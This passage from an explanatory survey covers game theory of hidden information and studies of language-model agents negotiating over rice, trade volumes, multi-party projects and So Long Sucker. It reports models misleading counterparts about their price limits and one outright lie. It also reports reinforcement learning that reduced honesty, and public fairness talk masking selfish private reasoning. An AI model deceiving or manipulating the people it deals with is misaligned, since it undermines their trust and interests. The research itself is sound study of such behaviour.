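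*Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a game of conquest in which the negotiation is closer to Catan's table talk. Each player has a secret objective and negotiates in private, and no deal is binding. Language-model agents kept their deals more reliably than people did, and accepted 67.6% of deals without a counter-offer, compared with 56.3% for people. Prompts based on these differences changed how the agents negotiated and raised their win rate from 22.2% to 32.7%. The main danger in such deals is that a player will break a promise, even one that was sincere when it was made.

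### The smuggler and the sheriff

Catan has no official who can check a player's cards. Farina, Ling and colleagues (2019), in *Correlation in Extensive-Form Games*, studied a game that does have one, a simplified version of the board game Sheriff of Nottingham. It goes as follows:

1. The smuggler secretly loads $n$ illegal items, up to a maximum that both players know.
2. He offers the sheriff a bribe, and the sheriff says yes or no. They repeat this for a fixed number of rounds.
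3. Only the last offer and answer count. If the sheriff accepts, he takes the bribe and lets the cargo pass. If he refuses, he inspects it.

*Better Regularization for Sequential Decision Spaces* (2021) explains that no money changes hands before the last round and that the sheriff can change his mind until then. The earlier offers are therefore cheap talk.

Let $v$ be the value of each item to the smuggler, $p$ the fine per item, $s$ the compensation for a false alarm and $b$ the last bribe.

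| Outcome | Smuggler | Sheriff |
|---|---|---|
| Sheriff accepts the bribe | $vn - b$ | $b$ |
| Sheriff inspects and finds items | $-pn$ | $pn$ |
| Sheriff inspects and finds nothing | $s$ | $-s$ |

With $v = 5$, $p = 1$ and $s = 1$, suppose the smuggler loads two items and offers a bribe of 2. If the sheriff accepts, the smuggler gets 10 − 2 = 8 and the sheriff gets 2. If he inspects, he collects a fine of 2 and the smuggler loses 2. The sheriff gets 2 either way, but the players' combined payoff is 10 if he accepts and 0 if he inspects. Fines and bribes only move money between the players, so only smuggled goods create a surplus. The model does not count any harm the smuggling might do to others.

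The smuggler never states what he is carrying, but he misleads the sheriff by loading ten items and offering the bribe he would offer for two. If the sheriff accepted, the smuggler would get 48, and the sheriff would collect a bribe of 2 instead of a fine of 10. A sheriff who expects this will refuse a bribe of 2 even from a smuggler who has only two items.

Without outside help, hidden cargo destroys most of the surplus. In a game with a ten-item cart, bribes of at most 2 and a single bribe round, the equilibrium is for the smuggler to load all ten items one time in eleven and otherwise leave the cart empty, hoping the sheriff will inspect it and owe compensation. The sheriff inspects about 82% of the time. Nobody pays a bribe, and the expected payoff is 0.82 points for the smuggler and zero for the sheriff.

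### How private recommendations help

Farina and colleagues add a mediator who privately recommends each move to a player when the player has to make it. A player can ignore a recommendation, but then receives no more. If no player can gain by disobeying, the recommendations form an *extensive-form correlated equilibrium*. Farina and colleagues looked for the equilibrium with the highest joint payoff.

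In one example, the cart holds three items, and there are two rounds of bribes, each of 0, 1 or 2. The mediator tells the smuggler to load either one item or three, with equal probability. Once he has loaded that number, the mediator picks a first-round bribe at random and tells him to offer it. This offer costs nothing and serves as a passcode. In the second round, the smuggler offers 2. The sheriff accepts this bribe if the passcode was right and inspects the cart if it was wrong.

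The sheriff learns from the passcode that the smuggler obeyed, but not whether the smuggler loaded one item or three. An inspection would bring the sheriff a fine of 2 on average, the same as the bribe, so he has no reason to refuse the bribe.

If the smuggler is told to load one item and obeys, he gets 5 − 2 = 3. If he loads three instead, the mediator stops advising him and he must guess the passcode. He then has a one-in-three chance of getting 13 and a two-in-three chance of losing 3, for an average of about 2.3. He therefore obeys, and the players average 8 and 2. With one bribe round, there is no free offer to use as a passcode, and they get only 3.89 and 1.43.

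Farina and colleagues also varied the size of the cart. Each cell gives the smuggler's payoff, then the sheriff's.

| Bribe rounds | Cart holds 1 item | Cart holds 2 | Cart holds 5 | Cart holds 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3 and 2 | 8 and 2 | 2.28 and 1.26 | 1.76 and 0.93 |
| Two | 3 and 2 | 8 and 2 | 8 and 2 | 7.26 and 1.82 |
| Three | 3 and 2 | 8 and 2 | 8 and 2 | 8 and 2 |

In a one-round game, both players do worse if the cart can hold five or ten items than if it can hold only two. The sheriff can safely take a bribe of 2 when the cart is small, because the smuggler can't be hiding more than two items, but has no such assurance when the cart is larger.

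Extra rounds help because they make the passcode longer. Suppose the mediator always recommends two items, which earns an obedient smuggler 8 points. If he loads $N$ items instead and has to guess one of $k$ passcodes, he expects

$$\frac{1}{k}(5N - 2) - \left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right)N$$

With two rounds there are three passcodes, and a smuggler who loads ten items cheats because he expects about 9.3 points from it. Adding a third round raises the number of passcodes to nine, and he obeys because he would expect to lose about 3.6 points by cheating. If the cart holds five items, three passcodes are enough to deter him, because he would expect only 4.3 points from cheating.

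The mediator has to withhold the passcode from a smuggler who loaded the wrong amount, even though the cargo is secret. Farina and colleagues describe recommendations in sealed envelopes that a player can open only at the matching point in the game, and suggest that cryptography could provide them. A smuggler who loaded ten items, for example, must be unable to open the envelope for two. The scheme keeps the cargo secret from the sheriff, but it needs a way to make the smuggler's access depend on what he really loaded.

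The payoffs are also calculated for players who reason perfectly. The sheriff in the example earns the same whether he inspects or accepts, so a small grudge or slight suspicion would make him refuse. *Computing Optimal Equilibria and Mechanisms via Learning in Zero-Sum Extensive-Form Games* (2023) uses the same game to test algorithms, so it also doesn't show how people or language models would treat the mediator's advice.

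### What makes a lie expensive

In Catan, a lie about cards can fail even without punishment, because a rival who has watched the dice and the trades may know it is false. Guhe and Lascarides give the example of a player who falsely says he has no wheat, hoping the other player will accept ore instead. This lie is safer after a 7 is rolled, when some of the liar's cards have changed hands out of sight, but he still risks exposure if he later spends the wheat.

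Players who discover a lie can refuse to trade with the liar. In experiments by Guhe and colleagues, an agent that traded only with the bank and ports won 12.7% of games, about half an average player's share. A liar would therefore win far fewer games if everyone refused to trade with him from the start, but most lies come to light later. In *The Effectiveness of Persuasion in The Settlers of Catan*, Guhe and Lascarides (2014) gave one agent the power to make all players stop trading with the leader for a round. The agent won 26.1% of games, barely more than average, when it could impose two such embargoes and used them once the leader had 7 points. If it waited until the leader had 8, it gained no significant advantage.

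These figures are upper limits, since the other players always joined the embargo. Real players lose a trading partner when they refuse to deal with a liar, and each may be tempted to make an exception for a good offer.

The sheriff gains from catching a smuggler because he keeps the fine. But he loses a point if he inspects an empty cart, so he doesn't want to inspect everyone. The threat of inspection is weak if fines are low. If each item is worth $v$ and carries a fine of $p$, a smuggler who offers no bribe gains on average from loading goods as long as the chance of inspection is below $v/(v+p)$. With items worth 5 and a fine of 1 per item, that threshold is 83%. With a fine of 10, it would be 33%.

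Losing the mediator's advice hurts the smuggler only because the sheriff uses a wrong passcode as a sign of which cart to inspect. The sheriff then expects to find goods worth more than the bribe, so he gains by carrying out the punishment. By contrast, a Catan player who punishes a liar by refusing a useful trade loses the benefit of that trade.

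## Language models bargaining in text with private facts

The trained agent in Taikun could choose from three fixed sentences, but an agent that writes its own messages can claim to be poor, praise its goods or invent a rival offer. Researchers then have to decide how to interpret these messages.

*Deal or No Deal?* by Lewis and colleagues (2017) is an early example, now mainly of historical interest. Two players divide a set of items, and neither knows what the items are worth to the other. The researchers trained agents for this one game, and some feigned interest in items they did not want, which meant they could later give those items up as if making a concession. More recent studies mostly start from general-purpose language models.

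### Withholding, misleading and lying

Suppose Ana sells rice and would accept anything above $1.29 for a kilogram. Ben asks for her lowest price. If she changes the subject, she withholds a fact. If she truthfully answers that the shop next door charges $2.50, she misleads him by omitting that she would take about half that. If she says she cannot go below $1.90, she states a falsehood.

A researcher who knows Ana's limit can check the falsehood directly. Somebody has to judge what Ben would infer from the misleading answer to catch it. Withholding is even harder to count, because a transcript rarely shows what a player chose not to mention. A high asking price does not count as any of the three. If Ana asks for $3, Ben may conclude her limit is high, but she has not said so.

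### Haggling over rice and bread

Miceli-Barone and colleagues measure all three kinds of behaviour on one scale. In their games, a buyer and a seller haggle over a cheap item such as a kilogram of rice or a loaf of bread. Each has a limit (the most the buyer will pay or the least the seller will accept), and the buyer's limit is always higher. In each of up to six rounds, both players send a message and a price at the same time. Once the prices meet or cross, they trade at the midpoint, as in Chatterjee and Samuelson's game. If they make no deal, both get nothing.

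In the four conditions, both players knew both limits, only the seller knew both, only the buyer knew both, or each player knew only its own. A player who did not know the other's limit knew the range it came from. Five models played copies of themselves, with 80 games in each condition.

The judge, GPT-5.2, read the messages, the prices and both true limits, but not the players' private notes. It rated how honest each informed player was about its limit and how readily each uninformed player believed what it was told.

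| Score | Honesty | Credulity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Lies outright about its limit | Ignores or questions everything |
| 1 | Misleads without technically lying | Engages, but distrusts the other player |
| 2 | Withholds facts, but does not mislead | Weighs claims critically |
| 3 | Is fairly open, but pursues its own interest | Tends to trust and not push back |
| 4 | Helps the other player even at its own expense | Trusts fully, even at its own expense |

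At least 97.5% of games in every condition ended in a deal, so hidden limits barely reduced the total surplus, but they did change how the players divided it.

| Model | Buyer's share, both informed | Buyer's share, only buyer uninformed | Seller's share, only seller uninformed | Honesty of informed seller / buyer | Credulity of uninformed buyer / seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 70% | 68% | 1.09 / 1.02 | 2.58 / 2.59 |
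| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 69% | 64% | 1.04 / 1.01 | 2.28 / 2.61 |
| GPT-5.2 | 53% | 66% | 62% | 1.20 / 1.16 | 2.25 / 2.35 |
| GPT-5.5 | 50% | 59% | 67% | 1.13 / 1.26 | 2.31 / 2.51 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 58% | 64% | 1.25 / 1.23 | 2.48 / 2.69 |

The standard prediction favours the better-informed player, but here the uninformed one took most of the surplus, with every model and in both roles.

The four conditions also allow a cleaner comparison, in which only one player's knowledge of the other's limit changes. There are 20 such comparisons, covering two roles, two levels of knowledge for the other player and five models. In all 20, the player got a larger share when it did not know the other's limit, by between 2 and 22 percentage points.

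Players lost by keeping their own limits hidden. A Claude Sonnet seller who knew the buyer's limit got 48% of the surplus when the buyer also knew the seller's limit, and 29% when the buyer did not. By contrast, in the game where Ben named a single price for a card, Ana gained by hiding what the card was worth to her.

### Why ignorance paid

The prediction comes from games in which an informed player can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer or make its position believable by delaying. In this game, both players name a price in every round, and neither can make a final offer alone. This difference in rules could explain why knowing more did not help, but it could not explain why knowing more hurt.

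Mistaken beliefs do not explain it either. If uninformed players had aimed for an equal split but misjudged the other player's limit, prices would have been close to the equal split implied by their beliefs. Miceli-Barone and colleagues calculated that split and found that prices missed it by about as much as they missed the true equal split. With an uninformed Claude Sonnet buyer, the average gaps were 22% and 21% of the surplus, respectively.

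Deception should have pushed prices the other way, because the informed players misled the uninformed players, who were somewhat inclined to trust them. Miceli-Barone and colleagues write at one point that the uninformed players therefore made costly concessions, but their price data show the reverse. They later suggest that the informed players' claims were not credible enough to move the price, but this fits poorly with credulity scores above the neutral point of 2.

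Opening offers are a more promising explanation. Miceli-Barone and colleagues observe that the informed player conceded towards an extreme price set by the uninformed player. Knowing the other player's limit may itself make a player open more modestly, since the other player would lose money by accepting a price beyond that limit.

Suppose the rice seller's limit is $1.65 and the buyer's is $2.55. If the seller knows the buyer's limit but the buyer knows only that the seller's is between $1.20 and $2.10, the seller opens at $2.55 and the buyer at $1.20. If they then concede at the same rate, they meet at about $1.88, and the buyer gets 75% of the surplus. If both know each other's limits, the buyer opens at $1.65 and the seller at $2.55. If neither does, the buyer opens at $1.20 and the seller at $3.00. In both of these cases they meet at $2.10 and split the surplus equally.

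This simple model reproduces the main pattern and fits one published game well. A Claude Opus seller that had not been told the buyer's limit of $2.64 opened at $3.20 for a loaf of bread, and the buyer opened at $1.50. They settled on $2.30, which is close to the $2.35 midpoint of their opening offers and well above the equal split of $1.98.

One game is weak evidence, though, and a concern for fairness could produce the same pattern. Only an informed player can see when a price would be lopsided, and it may hold back for that reason. Fixing both players' opening offers would help separate the two explanations.

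### What the honesty scores mean

The informed players' honesty scores averaged between 1.01 and 1.26, so they were mostly misleading. Miceli-Barone and colleagues say that outright lies were rare, but the bread seller told one when it claimed that it could not go below $2.30. Its limit was $1.32, and the judge gave it 0 for honesty.

The honesty scale mixes truthfulness with generosity, since a player can score 4 only by helping the other at its own expense. Similarly, the judge's instructions describe a buyer with a credulity score of 1 as both distrustful and ruthless, so hard bargaining may lower the score of a buyer who believed everything it was told.

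Miceli-Barone and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, rewarding it for its share of the surplus. After training, a buyer given both limits lowered the price by about 45% of the surplus, and its honesty score fell by about 0.35 points. A trained seller given both limits raised the price by 35% or 47% of the surplus, depending on the training method, and its honesty score fell by 0.44 or 0.72 points. With the method that raised prices more, the average deal was above the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyer lost money on average. The share of games that ended in a deal also fell by 28 percentage points.

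Training one model to play both roles did not teach it to cooperate with itself. In games where only the seller was uninformed, one such model realised 90% of the possible surplus before training and 83% after.

Like Efstathiou and Lemon's Taikun agent, the model received no reward for deception itself. But Miceli-Barone and colleagues note that a trained model's messages stayed bland while its prices became extreme. In one game, a trained seller's message proposed a fair price that would benefit both sides, but the asking price was $7.00, above the buyer's limit of $6.17. The lower honesty scores may therefore partly reflect harsher prices rather than more false statements.

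### When there may be no deal to make

Players in those games could safely assume that some price would suit them both. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) included 600 cases, and in 200 of them no price suited both players, so the right result was no deal. Each player knew its own limit and the product's price history. The seller posted a price, and the players then took turns for up to ten rounds.

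Every pairing of five models from 2025 played all 600 cases, for a total of 15,000 games. Bergemann and colleagues measured the results against full efficiency, which is a strict standard given the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem.

On average, the models closed between 86% and 98% of the worthwhile deals as buyers and between 92% and 96% as sellers. OpenAI's o3 closed the most deals and took the largest share of the surplus in each role, 47% as a buyer and 77% as a seller. As a seller, it opened at about three times its limit, while the others opened at about twice theirs, and it then conceded faster than they did. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer, yet it closed the fewest deals and took only 24% of the surplus.

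Hard bargaining also produced losing deals. When no price suited both sides, GPT-4.1 sellers still accepted a loss in 11.5% of their games against o3. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 9.5%. This happened even though the prompt gave bargaining advice and told models to check their profit before acting.

Bergemann and colleagues recorded prices and deals but did not measure any of the three kinds of dishonesty, so their results do not show whether o3's advantage came from firmness or from false claims in its messages.

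They also trained two Qwen3 models in two stages. In the first, the models learned to imitate games that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, had played against itself. This raised their share of the surplus in completed deals by 15 to 40 percentage points, but most versions closed fewer deals. When the larger model was selling to GPT-4.1, it closed 49% of worthwhile deals, down from 97%. The second stage, reinforcement learning against GPT-4.1, reversed both changes. The same seller then closed 99% of worthwhile deals and took 40% of the surplus, almost exactly the share it took before either stage.

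Bergemann and colleagues say their model learned to close deals because of its reward. It earned points for profit on any profitable deal, but none for either walking away or accepting a loss. Miceli-Barone and colleagues scored a loss as worse than no deal. Their model also faced an untrained opponent that gave way easily, which probably encouraged it to push harder. Reinforcement learning on profit can therefore make a model a tougher or softer negotiator, depending on details such as how the reward scores losses.

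### Hiding demand from a supplier

The players in these two studies negotiate only over price. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), a shop and its supplier also decide how much to trade, so a hidden fact can shrink the surplus even when they reach a deal.

The buyer knows whether to expect sales of about 80 units or about 40, while the seller thinks the two are equally likely. Each unit costs the seller $30 to make and sells in the shop for $60, so the order that creates the largest surplus is 80 units when demand is high and 40 when it is low. If the players compromise on 60, and demand follows a normal distribution with the study's standard deviation of 10, they realise about 83% of the possible surplus when demand is high and 62% when it is low.

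A buyer with high demand would like the seller to think its demand is low, because the seller would then expect a smaller payment. A buyer whose demand really is low wants the seller to believe that. Placing a small order is better evidence of low demand than saying so, since a buyer with high demand would lose sales by ordering so little.

Liang and Xu compared the models with a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each player makes its best move given its beliefs and correctly revises those beliefs after seeing what the other player does. Equilibrium players agree after 1.25 rounds on average.

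Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba played copies of themselves in 2,160 games. They agreed 98.9% of the time and realised 95.4% of the possible surplus, but they took 2.98 rounds on average. The rules shrink each player's profit every round. For example, at a patience factor of 0.9, a profit of $100 agreed in round three counts as $81. After discounting, the models kept 66% of the possible surplus, compared with 96% in equilibrium. Because language models exchange offers in seconds, Liang and Xu treat the discounted figure as a stress test rather than an estimate of real losses.

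Buyers did surprisingly little to hide their demand. When they made the first offer, those with high demand asked for 77.8 units on average and those with low demand for 41.6, so the offer nearly revealed which type they were. Liang and Xu also classified what players were trying to do on each turn. On average, high-demand buyers tried to pass for low-demand buyers on 14% of their turns, while low-demand buyers tried to signal their type on 65% of theirs.

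These labels cover attempts to mislead through words or orders. A separate measure flagged players who appealed to fairness in public while their private reasoning was selfish. Google's models did this more often as sellers than as buyers, while Alibaba's did it more often as buyers. Neither measure identifies false statements separately.

The models split the surplus more evenly than they would in equilibrium. A patient buyer facing an impatient seller got 71%, compared with 91% in equilibrium, and an impatient buyer facing a patient seller got 40%, compared with 13%. The split also varied by the models' maker. Buyers averaged 40% of the surplus in games between OpenAI models, 50% between Google models and 70% between Alibaba models. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max took 91% when buying from a copy of itself, but only because the copy was a weak seller. When Qwen3-Max sold to the best OpenAI and Google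 models, it kept 27%.

The seller did not see the buyer's demand in any of the study's ten sets of games, so the results cannot show whether secrecy helped the buyer. They also cannot show whether the seller would have gained from knowing the demand, as the equilibrium suggests, or lost, as informed players did in the rice games.

### Why researchers separate offers from messages

A player's message "I could do $2" may be an offer, a hint or a remark about the market. Bergemann and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by giving models separate commands for making an offer, answering one and sending a message. Players can still bluff in their messages, but the software can record every binding price, check it against the player's limit and calculate each side's gain without interpreting any prose.

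Small ambiguities can have large effects. Liang and Xu had formal fields for offers but used a language model to extract the final terms from each conversation. A check turned up four contracts in which GPT-4o mini had given the unit price instead of the total. On an order of 40 units, that error makes the payment one-fortieth of what it should be.

In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026), errors in detecting agreements distorted a main result. Negotiations with a fixed format succeeded every time. Free-form negotiations seemed to do far worse until the researchers corrected the program that read them. They then succeeded about 97% of the time with one model and 93% with another. With 30 games per condition, the remaining differences from the fixed format amount to one or two games.

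Albayaydh and Zhao also ran auctions whose rules give a bidder no reason to bid anything but its true value. Honesty can be measured by comparing each bid with that value, so no judge has to interpret a conversation. One model bid its exact value in all 30 auctions, and the other did so in only one, though its bids were close.

Separating the two channels also lets researchers switch one off. When Liang and Xu removed messages and left only numbers, the buyer's share in games between copies of GPT-5-mini rose from 42% to 51%, while with some Google models the split shifted towards sellers. Removing messages from the rice games would show whether the informed players' misleading claims helped them.

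### Six parties with secret score sheets

In games with more players and more issues, each player has to discover what several others want. *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023) adapts a role-play exercise from negotiation courses. Six parties, including a developer, a funder and an environmental group, negotiate over five issues in a project such as an airport. Each issue has three to five options, which makes 720 possible deals.

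Each party has a secret sheet that gives points to each option, up to 100 for a whole deal, and a minimum total it will accept. The parties speak 24 times in all, and then the developer proposes a final deal. The deal passes if it meets the minimums of at least five parties, including the developer and the funder. In the base game, 55 of the 720 possible deals pass, and only 12 meet the minimums of all six parties.

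GPT-4 reached a passing deal in 81% of games and satisfied everyone in 33%. For GPT-3.5, the figures were 20% and 8%. Telling GPT-4 to infer the other parties' preferences before it spoke seemed to help, since its success rate was 60% without that step.

*[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games* (Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments with other models. Dropping the same step did not change the success rate of GPT-4o mini (55% of games) or Qwen2.5-72B (90%). Each rate comes from 20 games.

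The replication supports some of the original claims. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones in the base game, and lower minimum scores made agreement easier. A party told to be greedy kept a higher score, and a party targeted by a saboteur ended with a lower one.

Carrasco Pollo and colleagues describe the original claim that greed and sabotage harm the group as confirmed, but these behaviors did not always reduce the number of deals. Qwen2.5-72B's success rate fell from 85% to 15% when everyone was greedy. GPT-4o mini's rate rose from 55% to 80% when one player, an environmental group, was greedy, and to 90% when a saboteur could choose its victim. It rose in four of the six greedy or hostile versions that this model played.

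Carrasco Pollo and colleagues dispute that the games can rank models objectively. Mistral-Small succeeded in 80% of base games, compared with 55% for GPT-4o mini, but in another of the original games Mistral-Small never succeeded and GPT-4o mini again managed 55%. The games also vary little in subject. All the original ones concern construction projects, as do all ten new scenarios that Carrasco Pollo and colleagues generated with the original instructions.

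A party can also do well in these games without persuading anyone. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues wrote a simple program in which each party changes a proposed deal in its own favor, one randomly chosen issue at a time, until the deal meets its minimum. The program passed 63% of base games and satisfied all six parties in 47%, more than GPT-4 did.

The games don't measure very well whether models withhold private facts. Abdelnabi and colleagues told players not to reveal their scores and had GPT-4 check their public answers for any mention of them. GPT-4 players never leaked their scores, while GPT-3.5 players leaked scores in 25% of their answers. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues found that most leaks in their runs came from a software fault. Players wrote private notes before a labelled public answer, and if a model omitted the label, the program showed its notes to everyone.

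They fixed this and then searched public answers for the labels that mark private notes. The new measure still catches formatting mistakes, and it would miss a player who wrote in plain words that an option was worth 30 points to it. Neither version checks whether a party's statements are true. If an environmental group swore that it would never accept a site it secretly scores highly, both versions would count its secret as kept.

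## Ransom and captured pieces: So Long Sucker and buyout games

In a ransom negotiation, one player holds a piece that another player needs. The holder has little use for the piece and bargains by threatening to keep or destroy it. A player who refuses the demand can end up worse off than before, whereas two language models that fail to agree on a price for rice do not. If the player pays to get the piece back, the exchange is a *buyout*.

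In the invented round, Chloe demands 9 coins for a red card worth 10 points to Ana and 1 to herself. She can't justify that price by the card's value to her, so Ana will pay it only if she believes Chloe would rather lose the sale than accept less.

### Captured chips in So Long Sucker

The game theorists Mel Hausner, John Nash, Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik invented So Long Sucker in 1950 and published its rules in 1964, according to De Carufel and Jerade's *So Long Sucker* (2024). Each of the four players starts with seven chips of its own colour. All chips stay in view, and the last player left in the game wins.

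- On its turn, a player puts any chip it holds in an empty space or on top of a pile. It then gives the next move to any player, itself included, whose colour is not in that pile. If the pile contains every player's colour, the move goes to the player whose most recent chip lies deepest.
- Two chips of the same colour in a row capture the pile for the player of that colour. That player destroys one chip from the pile, takes the rest and moves next.
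- A chip of another player's colour is a *prisoner*. Its holder can destroy it or give it to someone else at any time, but cannot attach conditions to the gift or take it back. Players cannot give away chips of their own colour.
- A player who receives the move but has no chips is out, unless someone with a prisoner donates one. If everyone refuses, the move returns to whoever gave it.
- Players can agree to anything at the table, and no rule punishes them for breaking an agreement.

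A player that has run short of chips rarely has prisoners to offer and can't give away chips of its own colour. In return for help, it usually has to play where the other player wants and choose who goes next as that player wishes.

De Carufel and Jerade give an example in which Yellow is low on chips and has the move. If Red moved next, it could capture a pile containing a yellow chip. Yellow plays a blue chip in an empty space and gives Red the move. Red captures the pile, destroys a blue chip from it and hands the yellow one to Yellow. Yellow gave Red the move before getting the yellow chip, which Red could have kept.

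Because the chips are public, Yellow could work out exactly what Red would gain by cheating, but not whether Red intended to cheat. In Cattle Trade, a player who could see the face-down money cards would know whether an offer was a bluff, but So Long Sucker has no hidden cards that would reveal Red's intention.

### A rescue, move by move

Suppose Ana plays red, Ben blue, Chloe green and Dan yellow.

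1. Ben plays a blue chip in an empty space and gives the move to Ana, who has no chips.
2. Chloe, the only player with prisoners, holds two red chips. She offers Ana one if Ana will play it in an empty space and give Chloe the next move.
3. Ana agrees, and Chloe hands over the chip.
4. Ana plays the chip and either gives Chloe the move or doesn't.

Chloe has to release the chip first, because Ana can't give her the next move until she has a chip to play. Ana could then cheat by giving the move to Dan. If a pile has red on top, she could also add her chip to it, capture the pile, and win at least one chip and the next move.

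Chloe can see such a pile and refuse to help. She can't prevent Ana from giving the move to Dan, but keeping her second red chip makes that less likely, because Ana will have no chips again once she has played and may soon need another rescue. If Chloe had given her both chips at once, Ana would have had less reason to keep her word.

### Who should go first

Suppose Ana and Chloe have agreed on 6 coins for the red card. If Ana pays first, Chloe can keep both the coins and the card, which is worth 1 point to her, or demand a second payment. Ana's 6 coins are gone whatever she does, and the card would still bring her 10 points, so she may well pay again. If Chloe hands over the card first, Ana can keep both the card and her coins. Neither player wants to go first if she expects the other to cheat, and if they don't trade, they lose the 9 points of surplus.

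Paying first is safer if Ana would refuse a second demand. Chloe would then gain only 1 point by keeping the item after Ana paid, whereas Ana would gain 6 by withholding payment if Chloe handed it over first. A ransom item is by definition worth less to its holder than to the payer, so a holder who can't demand a second payment has little reason to keep it.

Repeated play can supply the missing trust. Let $v$ be the card's value to the payer, $h$ its value to the holder and $P$ the price. Suppose that after each deal there is a chance $\delta$ of another like it, and that a player who has been cheated never deals with the cheat again. The expected number of later deals is $\delta/(1-\delta)$. A holder who has been paid gains $h$ by cheating but loses $P-h$ on each later deal, so she keeps her word if

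$$\delta \geq \frac{h}{P}$$

When the holder goes first, the payer keeps her word if $\delta \geq P/v$. In this example, a one-in-six chance of another deal is enough to keep Chloe honest when Ana pays first, but it takes a 60% chance to keep Ana honest when Chloe goes first.

But Chloe has a reason to keep buying cards that Ana needs if she can rely on Ana to pay. Ana might do better in the long run by becoming known for refusing.

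Players can also split a deal into instalments if the goods can be divided. *Equilibrium Analysis of the Possibilities of Unenforced Exchange in Multiagent Systems* (Sandholm and Lesser, 1995) studies exchanges between software agents when nobody enforces the deal. Suppose Chloe holds four chips, each worth 4 coins to Ana and 1 to herself, and sells them for 3 each. If Ana pays all 12 coins first, Chloe gains 4 by keeping the chips. If Ana pays for one chip at a time, Chloe would lose more in later sales than she would gain by cheating on any of the first three. She would gain only by keeping the last chip, which is worth 1 coin to her.

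That small temptation is enough to undo the whole deal, by the same backward reasoning that predicts no exchanges in Colored Trails when players know when the game will end. Something outside the deal therefore has to keep Chloe honest at the end, but it can be weaker if the deal uses instalments. If cheating would cost her 2 coins in other business, she would honour all four instalments but not a lump-sum payment of 12.

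With a binding contract, it doesn't matter who goes first. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2023) found in *Get It in Writing* that such contracts could lead learning agents to high joint payoffs in simulations of traffic, pollution and shared resources. But a contract doesn't settle the price of a ransom. Chloe could even make her threat believable by signing a contract that obliged her to burn the card unless Ana paid 9 coins.

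### When a threat to destroy is believable

Without such a contract, Ana has good reason to doubt the threat. Once Ana refuses to pay 9, Chloe can burn the card and get nothing, keep it for 1 point or sell it for 2 coins. If Chloe cares only about her own score, she will sell it.

Ana may still worry that Chloe will lose her temper. Selten (1976), in *Simple Game Model of Kidnapping*, built a model around that worry, which Iqbal, Masson and Abbott (2017), in *Kidnapping model*, set out and extended. The kidnapper demands $D$ and the family offers $C$. The kidnapper never gains by killing the hostage, but does so anyway with probability

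$$\alpha = a\left(1 - \frac{C}{D}\right)$$

where $a$, between 0 and 1, measures how likely the kidnapper is to react violently to an offer of nothing. Otherwise the kidnapper takes the offer and releases the hostage. The model assumes that the family pays only on release, so it leaves out the problem of who goes first.

If losing the hostage would cost the family $W$ and nobody ever catches the kidnapper, the most profitable demand is

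$$D^* = \frac{a}{1+a}\,W$$

This is the highest demand that the family would meet in full. For the red card, with $W = 10$ and $a = 0.5$, it is about 3.3 coins. If Chloe demanded 9, Ana's best reply would be to offer half a coin and accept a 47% risk of losing the card. Even if Chloe were almost certain to burn the card when offered nothing, her best demand would rise only to just under 5.

In the model, refunding ransoms doesn't by itself make kidnapping less profitable. Suppose the authorities catch the kidnapper with probability $q$, whether or not the hostage survives, and return any ransom. The family is then willing to pay more, and the best demand rises to $D^*/(1-q)$. At $q = 0.5$, Chloe would demand 6.7 coins instead of 3.3 and keep them half the time, so her average takings wouldn't change. Only a further penalty for being caught would reduce her profit. Iqbal and colleagues add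 that if capture is more likely after a release than after a killing, the kidnapper may have a rational motive to kill. Similarly, a rule that punished Chloe for taking ransoms but not for burning cards could give her a reason to burn them.

Rasmusen (2005), in *Dynamic Games with Symmetric Information*, discusses two other things that can make a threat credible, using the example of meritless lawsuits brought to extract a settlement. One is paying the costs of the threat in advance, so that they no longer count against carrying it out. The other is a non-monetary motive, which for Chloe might be spite.

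In So Long Sucker, spite and self-interest often coincide. Only one player survives, so a holder may gain by destroying a rival's chip. When the rival needs rescuing, she doesn't have to destroy it. She can eliminate the rival by refusing to hand over the chip, then play it herself later.

Once only two players remain, a prisoner is nearly useless to its holder. De Carufel and Jerade show that a player who puts an enemy chip in an empty space has to move again, so playing the chip gains no time. In one endgame strategy they define, a player discards the enemy chips from the longer piles it captures. If Chloe threatened to discard Ana's chips, Ana would readily believe her but couldn't ransom them, because returning any chip would help Chloe's only remaining opponent. A ransom works only if the holder would carry out the threat when unpaid but would rather be paid. In So Long Sucker, that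 usually requires a third player whom both the holder and the chip's owner want to beat.

### Language models at the table

*Reinforcing Competitive Multi-Agents for Playing 'So Long Sucker'* (2024) proposes the game as a test of coalitions and betrayal for agents trained by reinforcement learning. The main evidence on language models comes from the developer of a free online version, who published two reports in 2026 under the title *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game*. Neither report was peer reviewed, and they contradict each other on a central result.

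The first report covers 162 games played in January 2026 by Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-OSS 120B, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 32B. The models could send public messages and write private notes. In 16 of the games, four copies of Gemini played each other. The win rates below are for the other 146 games and come from the second report.

| Model | 3 chips each | 5 chips each | 7 chips each |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 67% | 40% | 20% |
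| Gemini 3 Flash | 9% | 40% | 70% |
| Qwen3 32B | 19% | 15% | 0% |
| Kimi K2 | 5% | 5% | 10% |

The first report gives seven-chip figures of 90% for Gemini and 10% for GPT-OSS. All the seven-chip percentages are multiples of ten, so they could come from as few as ten games. Gemini probably did better in longer games, but the size of its lead is very uncertain.

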